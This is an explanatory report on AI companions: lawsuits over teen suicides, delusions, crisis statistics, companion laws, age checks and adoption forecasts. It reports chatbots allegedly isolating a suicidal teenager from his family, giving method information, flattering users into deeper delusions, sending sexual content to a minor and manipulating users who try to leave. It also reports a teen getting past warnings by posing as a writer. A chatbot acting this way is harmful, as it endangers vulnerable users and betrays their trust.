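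Even a perfect credential would show only that an account belongs to a unique person, not that the person writes the posts. With one credential each, the Zurich researchers could have run only a few accounts instead of 34, and the 17,000 people behind Moltbook could not have registered 1.5 million agents. But people can sell or rent out their credentials, and the Russian campaign's local staff would all have qualified for one. The scheme is therefore most useful against one operator posing as many people, and does little about a dating app match who uses ChatGPT to write their messages.

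People who know each other can use simpler checks. Someone who gets a desperate call in a relative's voice can hang up and call the relative's usual number, or ask for a word the family agreed on in advance. Neither check requires handing anything to a company, but they don't help with strangers.

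## How are children and people in crisis harmed, and what protects them?

Several families say that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide, and some users have become deluded, or more deeply deluded, while talking to one. Some of the messages are disturbing, but none of the court cases described here has produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death. Lawmakers and companies have responded mainly with reminders, age checks and crisis referrals, and there is little evidence yet on how well these work. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988. In Britain and Ireland, Samaritans answer on 116 123.)

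### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. According to Nguyen and colleagues, she alleges that he became deeply attached to one character, withdrew from offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the conversations were sexual.

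In May 2025, the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish why Setzer died. The free speech ruling was provisional, because the judge wrote only that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that point.

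The case will probably never produce a verdict, because Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with suits by families in Colorado, Texas and New York. Nolan reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

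Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. The company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A new owner could change the app's safety rules, except where the law requires them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents say he was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. He died in April 2025, and they sued OpenAI that August.

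The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, discouraged him from telling them how he felt and drew him away from his family. Shi and colleagues quote one message from the family's Senate testimony, in which ChatGPT told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that nobody intervened.

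OpenAI denies responsibility. It says he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he got around its warnings, for example by pretending he was creating a character. It also says the chatbot directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. That is compatible with the family's account, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in another. The chat logs record what ChatGPT wrote, but nobody can tell from them what he would have done without it.

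The case is still open. In February 2026, a California court ordered twelve suits against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). One judge in San Francisco now handles the preliminary questions the suits share, but each family still has to prove its own case. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August. By December, the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

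A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by showing that a defective design caused the harm, even if OpenAI was careful. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case the families would generally have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Neither category fits very well. OpenAI supplies the same system to millions of people, as a manufacturer does, but the system produces a different conversation for each of them.

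### Newer lawsuits

Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes the original group of cases as arising from GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. One of the newer suits concerns later conversations with Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family says he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

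KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports Mathias's father's account that ChatGPT's philosophical talk persuaded his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer. If the family is right, the problem persisted after GPT-4o and despite the safeguards OpenAI had announced the previous autumn, though we can't tell from one case how often those safeguards fail.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A claim about misleading the public may be easier to prove than a claim about a death, because it depends largely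 on what the company said and knew.

### Delusions

Journalists have described users who came to believe that a chatbot was conscious, was channelling spirits or had revealed a conspiracy to them. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility of such beliefs in a 2023 editorial.

A sycophantic chatbot could plausibly strengthen a person's strange belief by agreeing with it and adding details, where a friend would usually question it. The chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier agreement, so a long conversation can drift further from reality with each turn. Stored memories could also carry the belief into the next chat.

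The evidence that chatbots make people ill comes mostly from news reports and lawsuits. In a suit filed in July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened delusions he already had and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In another suit, the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself blames ChatGPT for both deaths. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) reports that a federal judge let this suit continue in April 2026, but the ruling concerned its overlap with a state court case and did not address whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

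Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Someone in a manic episode may sleep very little and talk a great deal, and at four in the morning there may be nothing but a chatbot to talk to. Individual reports can't show whether the chatbot started an episode, worsened it or just recorded it. It seems more likely that chatbots aggravate existing illness than that they often cause psychosis in healthy people, but nobody has good numbers on either.

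### How many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT?

OpenAI published estimates in October 2025. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week. About 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder converted the shares into numbers of people:

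800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

If ChatGPT responded well to 99% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal intent each week, it would still fail 12,000 of them. At the same rates, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million people with signs of suicidal intent and 700,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

These categories overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, because many of the same people will appear in several weeks. OpenAI also calls the figures rough estimates. Because the conditions are so rare, even a small error rate could distort the counts. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would add 800,000 people.

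The estimates are useful as a measure of how often ChatGPT has a chance to help or harm someone in serious trouble. They don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. In national surveys, about 5% of American adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users.

### Users who say a chatbot helped them survive

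Some people credit an AI companion with keeping them alive. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 (3%) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but as with the lawsuits, nobody knows what would have happened without the app. The students also used an older, much simpler version of Replika.

A survey can't reach anyone who died, and people don't sue a company whose chatbot helped them through a crisis. Comparing the 30 students with the 33 lawsuits therefore can't show whether the harms and benefits are about equal.

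A randomised trial offers better evidence that a chatbot can help people with mental illness. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth reported that symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in people who used Therabot, a chatbot the researchers had designed for therapy, than in people on a waiting list. The trial had 210 participants, and staff monitored the conversations and could step in. Companion apps and general-purpose assistants don't normally have such supervision, so the result shows what a carefully run service might do.

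### What the rules require

The table compares four sets of rules. China's are those in the December 2025 draft, and final rules can differ from a draft.

| Rules | What they cover | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled; publish and follow a procedure for suicidal users; for known minors, limit sexual content and give a reminder every three hours to take a break |
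| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | AI designed to simulate a sustained human relationship | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; tell all users at the start, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human |
| China's draft on human-like interactive AI | Services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally | Disclose that the service is an AI; suggest a break after two hours; have a person take over if a user threatens suicide; obtain a guardian's consent before a minor uses an emotional companion |
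| EU AI Act, disclosure duty in force since August 2026 | AI that interacts directly with people | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |

California lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while New York relies on its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day. China's draft would also bar services from obstructing users who want to leave, which would cover many of the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The EU's requirement to tell users they are talking to an AI adds little for someone who knowingly downloads an AI girlfriend, but the Act also bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits weaknesses such as their age, in ways likely to cause significant harm.

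In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent company, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry can lead to enforcement, but doesn't itself require any company to change its product.

Character.AI went further than these laws require. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18, and it introduced a system for checking ages. Nolan notes that the company was facing lawsuits and the federal inquiry at the time.

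### Do reminders help?

Reminders that a chatbot is an AI probably do little for people who already know this, as most companion users do. When Setzer used Character.AI, a message above the chat already told users that characters made everything up. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery swayed people even when it was labeled as coming from an AI. A reminder also doesn't contradict many of the delusions described above, because a person who thinks an AI has become conscious agrees that it is an AI.

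Telling people that they are talking to an AI is more useful against deception. It would help someone who has met an AI on a dating site, and perhaps a young child who is unsure what is alive. People also feel less close to a partner once they believe it is an AI, but repeated reminders don't correct any false belief in companion users who already know they are talking to one.

Few conversations will last long enough to trigger a three-hour reminder. Nguyen and colleagues used chats that 130 Character.AI and Replika users had donated to an earlier study, and the median history contained only 47 messages. At the dataset's average message lengths, that is about 1,400 words, which most people could read and write in under an hour. The reminder would mainly reach the heaviest users, who are the right people to reach, but someone could spend two and a half hours with a companion every night and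 never see it.

A suggestion to take a break may be more useful than a reminder that the companion is an AI, because it gives the user an easy point at which to stop. The AI reminder could also hurt lonely people if it appears at a bad moment and makes them feel that nobody is there. Companies could test this by randomly assigning heavy users to a break prompt, an AI reminder or neither, then measuring distress, sleep and time in the app.

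### Do age checks work?

Children can get past a date-of-birth question by lying. Companies can instead estimate age from a selfie, infer it from how someone uses the service, or ask for an identity document. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, software that estimated age from photographs was off by about three years on average, so many 16-year-olds will pass as adults. A company can require further proof from anyone whose estimated age is under 25, which catches more teenagers but forces many young adults to show identification.

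Teenagers can also borrow an older sibling's account or switch to an app that doesn't check. When Britain began enforcing age checks on pornography sites in July 2025, apps that disguise a user's location rose to the top of its download charts. A teenager who can't use Character.AI can choose from hundreds of other companion apps, some of them less careful, so a fall in the number of underage accounts is weak evidence that children are safer.

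California's law gives companies a reason not to check users' ages closely, because its extra protections apply only to users the company knows are minors. The states suing OpenAI argue that it has not taken appropriate steps to find out whether its users are children. In 2026, OpenAI began rolling out software that infers users' ages from their behaviour and gives likely minors a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Adults it mistakes for minors can correct the error with a selfie or identity document, which means giving up some privacy.

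### Can software recognise a crisis?

In September 2025, OpenAI said it was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way to add trusted contacts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

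The improvement was smaller when clinicians judged difficult test cases. KTNV reports that they found 52% fewer problematic answers about suicide and self-harm from the newer model than from GPT-4o. We can't tell from a relative reduction how many problematic answers remain. If GPT-4o had failed in 40 of 100 cases, the newer model would still fail in about 19. The reported reductions are also the company's own figures, and test cases can't show whether the newer model made anyone safer.

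Nguyen and colleagues point out that most safety tests score one reply at a time, and so miss harm that builds up gradually, such as months of messages encouraging someone to withdraw from their family. They tested whether openly available language models could find 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance in users' chats. At least one setup detected 12 of them satisfactorily, though performance on the rarest behaviours is uncertain. They recommend that companions respond in stages as several warning signs recur, rather than react strongly to one message.

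Any system for detecting crises will produce many false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose a system screens a million users, 1,500 of whom are at risk of suicide, and correctly classifies 99% of each group. It will flag 1,485 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not, so only 13% of its alarms will be correct.

That may be acceptable if the response is to display a helpline number, which barely inconveniences a user who doesn't need it, but it is a serious problem if the response is to call the police or a parent. A false alarm could reveal a teenager's sexuality to a hostile family, and even a correct alarm could endanger a child whose parent is the cause of the distress. People who know that a chatbot may report them could also stop mentioning suicide to it. China's draft limits false alarms by requiring a human to take over only after an explicit threat, but this would miss people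 who only hint.

### Do companion laws miss general-purpose assistants?

Shi and colleagues argue that laws aimed at companion apps protect only a small share of the people who get emotional support from AI. The Raine case, for example, concerns an assistant that a teenager had first used for homework. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, far more people had sought company or support from general-purpose assistants than from systems designed for companionship.

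The criticism fits New York's law better than California's. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a relationship, but only if they remember the user, keep up a personal dialogue and ask unprompted questions about emotions. A company could argue that its assistant doesn't do all of this. California's law covers chatbots that are capable of sustaining a relationship, except those used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT clearly has that capability, so it is probably covered. Shi and colleagues accept that California's definition is reasonably broad, but they want lawmakers to remove any doubt.

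They also want rules that address gradual change. Companies would have to warn new users that the AI may change whom they turn to for support, and tell them when a conversation moves from a task to their feelings. The chatbot would regularly encourage people to share their concerns with a friend, relative or professional, and independent auditors would examine whether heavy emotional use is associated with less human contact. The audits seem particularly worthwhile because outsiders can currently learn little from company data.

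The proposal to limit memory in emotional conversations has weaker support. Kirk and colleagues found that memory had little or no effect on most measures of attachment. Limiting memory might reduce sycophancy, which rises when a model has a profile of the user. But a chatbot that has no record of a user's earlier conversation about suicide can't take it into account later.

### Free speech and access to support

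In the United States, companies can challenge these laws under the First Amendment. They may argue that a chatbot's output is speech, that adults have a right to receive it, and that a required warning forces companies to speak. Courts tend to accept short factual disclosures more readily than limits on content, so requiring a notice that a chatbot is an AI is probably safer than banning certain conversations. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. That ruling concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, so it doesn't settle whether a state can stop a 16-year-old from talking to an AI about a bad day.

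Restrictions can also remove support that someone depends on. When Character.AI announced its ban, lawyers for families suing the company worried about the effect on young users who were already emotionally dependent, according to Nolan. The company reduced their chat time in stages over about four weeks, which was gentler than an overnight cut-off, but it couldn't ensure they had anyone else to talk to.

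California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection when he vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. The vetoed bill would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products. The bill's supporters could reply that companies should not offer children a product until they can make it safe. The strength of that reply depends partly on what children would do instead. A teenager who loses a chatbot might talk to a parent, find a worse app or tell nobody.

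## How common will AI companions become?

More people will probably use AI for company over the next few years, but the current figures don't suggest that most people soon will. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship. That share is the product of two others:

49% who use chatbots × 8% of those users who use them for companionship ≈ 4%

Even if every adult used a chatbot, only 8% would treat it as company unless users' habits also changed. Forecasts of much higher figures therefore depend mainly on existing users starting to treat their chatbots as company.

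### What is driving growth

Chatbot use is growing fast. In August 2024, 33% of American adults told Pew they had ever used a chatbot. In February 2026, 49% said they ever use one. Pew changed the wording in between, but the growth is probably real, because the older question counted anyone who had tried a chatbot once and so should have included more people. Women have caught up with men, who were 11 points ahead in 2024, and people in their 30s and 40s have nearly caught up with those under 30.

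Chatbots have also become warmer. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score every reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). That is a steep rise on a ten-point scale, but the prompts came from a test written to draw out this behaviour, so everyday replies may have changed less. The analysis also gave every model equal weight, regardless of how many people used it.

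The trend probably can't boost adoption for long. In the researchers' month-long trial, people responded best to a moderately warm AI (λ = 0.5), and the typical 2025 model was already at about 0.28. Each full unit of λ added about 2.4 points on a similar automated scale, so at 0.95 points a year the remaining distance would take

(0.5 − 0.28) × 2.4 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.6 years

On that rough estimate, the typical model would have reached the most appealing level of warmth by about early 2026, and any more would put people off. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to stop making models warmer. OpenAI had already withdrawn its most flattering update in 2025, and many users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o. The data end in 2025, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

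Better voices let people talk to an AI when they can't type. In an Elon University survey, 39% of companion users had turned to AI to fill time, either because they were bored or while doing something else, such as driving or cooking (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). Gottfried and colleagues found that 35% of American adults have a smart speaker, so a company could bring a talking companion into many homes with a software update.

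New devices have had a harder time. Humane's AI Pin, a $699 wearable assistant, stopped working in February 2025, less than a year after its launch, when HP bought most of the company's assets. The maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, announced in December 2024 that it was closing, and parents had to explain to their children why the robot might stop talking. Wearables and robots could still catch on, but people would have to buy and charge another device, which they don't have to do for a companion on their phone.

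Memory may be a weaker attraction than it sounds. In the British trial, memory moved people's view of the AI only 3 points out of 100 towards "friend" and didn't make them like the AI more. It could matter more for keeping users than for attracting them, since someone who has told a companion about three years of their life would have to start again with a new one.

Use could also grow as today's young adults get older. Among Americans under 30, 7% use chatbots for companionship, compared with 4% of all adults, and 20% use them for emotional support or advice, compared with 10% of all adults. If these young adults kept their habits and every later generation adopted them at the same rate, the shares for all adults would eventually rise to 7% and 20%. This would take decades, and some people may drop the habit when they find a partner or have children.

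### What could slow it down

Most people who don't use chatbots say they're unlikely to start soon. When Pew asked them about the next 12 months, 40% said they were not at all likely to use one and 27% said not too likely. Another 20% were at least somewhat likely, and 12% weren't sure. As major reasons for not using chatbots, 60% cited lack of interest, 54% cited worry about their personal information and 45% cited distrust of chatbots' accuracy. Only 3% cited fear of other people's judgement.

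These answers are consistent with continued growth. Non-users make up 51% of adults, so if the 20% of them who think they might start all did so, they would add about 10 percentage points in a year, roughly the pace since 2024. Some of them won't follow through, and some other non-users will start because their phone or workplace adds a chatbot. But 10 points of new users would add less than one point to the share of adults who use AI for companionship, even if the new users were as interested in it as current users are. They may well be less interested, because non-users tend to be older.

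A bigger obstacle is that most chatbot users don't seem to want company from a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 72% of users think chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships with other people, while 13% think they help and 15% think they hurt. Companion users are more enthusiastic, but most still prefer talking to friends and family. Rainie and Husser also found that 36% of these users said they wouldn't miss it at all if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. In the British trial, the appeal of a very warm AI faded with use.

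Romance with an AI has even less appeal. Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) reports that 88% of 1,000 American adults were "not likely at all" to consider it, and about 8% were likely to some degree. In Elon's survey, about 2% of internet-using adults had used AI for romantic chat in the previous six months. Romantic use may therefore have some room to grow, though a few people in any online survey give joke answers, and others won't admit to an interest they find embarrassing.

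The public is also wary of AI in general. In Pew's survey, 40% expect it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expect a positive one, and 63% think it is advancing too quickly. In autumn 2025, New Yorkers wrote hostile graffiti across subway adverts for Friend, an AI pendant sold as a companion.

But wariness doesn't reliably stop people from using AI. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting a negative effect on society and 14% a positive one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that AI use was increasing while opinions of it were getting worse. People have complained about social media for years but kept using it, and the same could happen with AI companions.

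### Forecasts and current data

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, 10% of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI "a close friend" by July 2027. In May 2026, between 5% and 8% of internet-using American adults described AI as some kind of friend, depending on the question. The figure for a close friend would presumably be lower. About 6.5% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot". Among companion users, 32% of those under 45 gave this answer, compared with 10% of older users.

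The scenario seems to be right about the age pattern, and its figure is within reach if "close friend" is read loosely. On a strict reading, use would have to grow very quickly to reach that figure by July 2027. The figure is also a detail in a story, with no probability attached, and it comes just after a company releases a cheap AI that outperforms the company's typical employee.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected the share of adults who use AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships to rise from a starting figure of 6% to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. The share would have to grow by about 20% a year to reach 15% in five years, and then by about 7% a year to double by 2040.

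No survey here has repeated the experts' question, but Elon's data give an upper limit for May 2026. Of its companion users, who make up 27% of internet-using adults, 36% use AI daily for any purpose:

0.27 × 0.36 ≈ 10%

The share who use it daily for company or support must be lower than that, probably much lower, since on most days many of these people will ask only about things like work or recipes. Using a similar definition, Kirk and colleagues found that the daily share in Britain was 4% in spring 2025. The forecast of 15% by 2030 therefore looks possible but rather high. It would be more likely if assistants routinely started personal conversations.

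The median expert also expected much slower progress in AI than the leaders of the top AI companies did. If those leaders are right, companions could improve sooner than the panel expected, but getting better at mathematics or programming doesn't necessarily make an AI a better companion.

Industry leaders have made bolder but vaguer predictions. In an April 2025 podcast interview, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. He thought AI could meet part of that demand, though he doubted it would replace seeing people in person. That August, Sam Altman wrote that billions of people might soon rely on AI for advice about their most important decisions.

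Neither gave a date, and both run companies that would benefit. Altman's number would also require a larger share of chatbot users to seek emotional support or advice. In Pew's survey, 20% do. At that rate, two billion such people would require ten billion chatbot users, more than the world's population.

Companion users expect these relationships to spread. Rainie and Husser asked them how many people will have "important, friendly relationships with AI" in the future, and 30% said most people, 54% some people and 16% very few or no one. Among the heaviest AI users, 43% said "most people", compared with 14% of the lightest, so many respondents may be generalising from their own lives. Most respondents (58%) think people will definitely or probably form meaningful friendships with AI, but 57% think social isolation and loneliness will increase.

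Rainie calls companion users "harbingers" of a future in which many more people have such relationships. That may be right, but early adopters often differ from everyone else.

### Three plausible patterns

Many people could come to talk to AI after a bad day and still see their friends as often as before. A minority could confide mostly in AI and gradually lose touch with others. Or AI agents could take over much of people's routine contact, such as booking a table, haggling over a used car or asking a neighbour to move a fence. In that case, even people who never want an AI companion would have fewer small conversations.

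These patterns could all occur at once, and researchers can't distinguish them if they only ask survey respondents whether they have used AI for company. The table shows what each would look like on its own.

| What to measure | Supplement for many | Substitute for a minority | Agents handle routine contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults who use AI for company | Rises a lot | Rises a little | May not change |
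| Time spent talking to AI for company | Many people spend a little | A few people account for most of it | Little for most people |
| Time with friends and family | About the same | Falls sharply among heavy users | About the same |
| Brief contact with shops, neighbours and colleagues | About the same | Falls among heavy users | Falls for most people |

The current evidence best fits the view that AI companions supplement human company, because occasional emotional use is much more common than a preference for AI. In Elon University's survey, 11% of companion users, or about 3% of internet-using adults, would generally rather talk to AI than to friends or family. That roughly indicates how many people might be open to substituting AI for human company, though some of them probably still see their friends every week.

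Early signs of the agent pattern have also appeared, although they come from chatbots that only answer questions. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, some people who gave up AI assistants went back to asking relatives and colleagues for help. Agents could reduce such contact further by dealing with the other person for the user.

The most useful evidence would come from studies that follow the same people for several years, starting before they become heavy users, and record both who they spend time with and how they use AI. Companies could help by publishing data on whether emotional conversations are spread across many users or concentrated among a few.

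### If more people believe that AI is conscious

Wider belief in AI consciousness could change what people consider acceptable. Users might think it wrong to delete a companion, or expect a company to keep an old one running for the companion's sake as well as their own. Insulting a chatbot could seem cruel, and a husband's nightly chats with an AI girlfriend might look more like an affair. Some people would probably campaign for legal rights for AI.

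The same belief could make companions less popular, because someone who thinks a companion can suffer may feel uneasy about paying $15 a month for one that isn't free to leave.

The evidence that such a change is coming is weak. Kirk and colleagues found that talking to a warm AI for a month made people slightly more likely to believe that AI assistants are conscious, though most still thought they weren't. The researchers asked people at the end of the month, when the conversations were fresh, so the shift may not have lasted. They didn't test whether these beliefs changed how people treated AI or what rules they wanted for it.

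In global surveys, a third of people said they had felt that an AI seemed conscious. Many of them could have felt this briefly without believing it, much as they might feel sorry for a robot in a film. In one trial, AI seemed more conscious to people who discussed personal matters with it (by 5.4 points) and to those whose AI remembered earlier chats (by 4.5 points). Companies can therefore strengthen or weaken the impression through design, for example by training a companion not to claim a childhood.

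Even a lasting change in belief might not affect behaviour much. Many people accept that pigs can feel pain and still eat pork. Researchers could test the link by asking the same people every few years whether they think AIs are conscious, whether it is wrong to insult or delete them, and whether the law should protect them.
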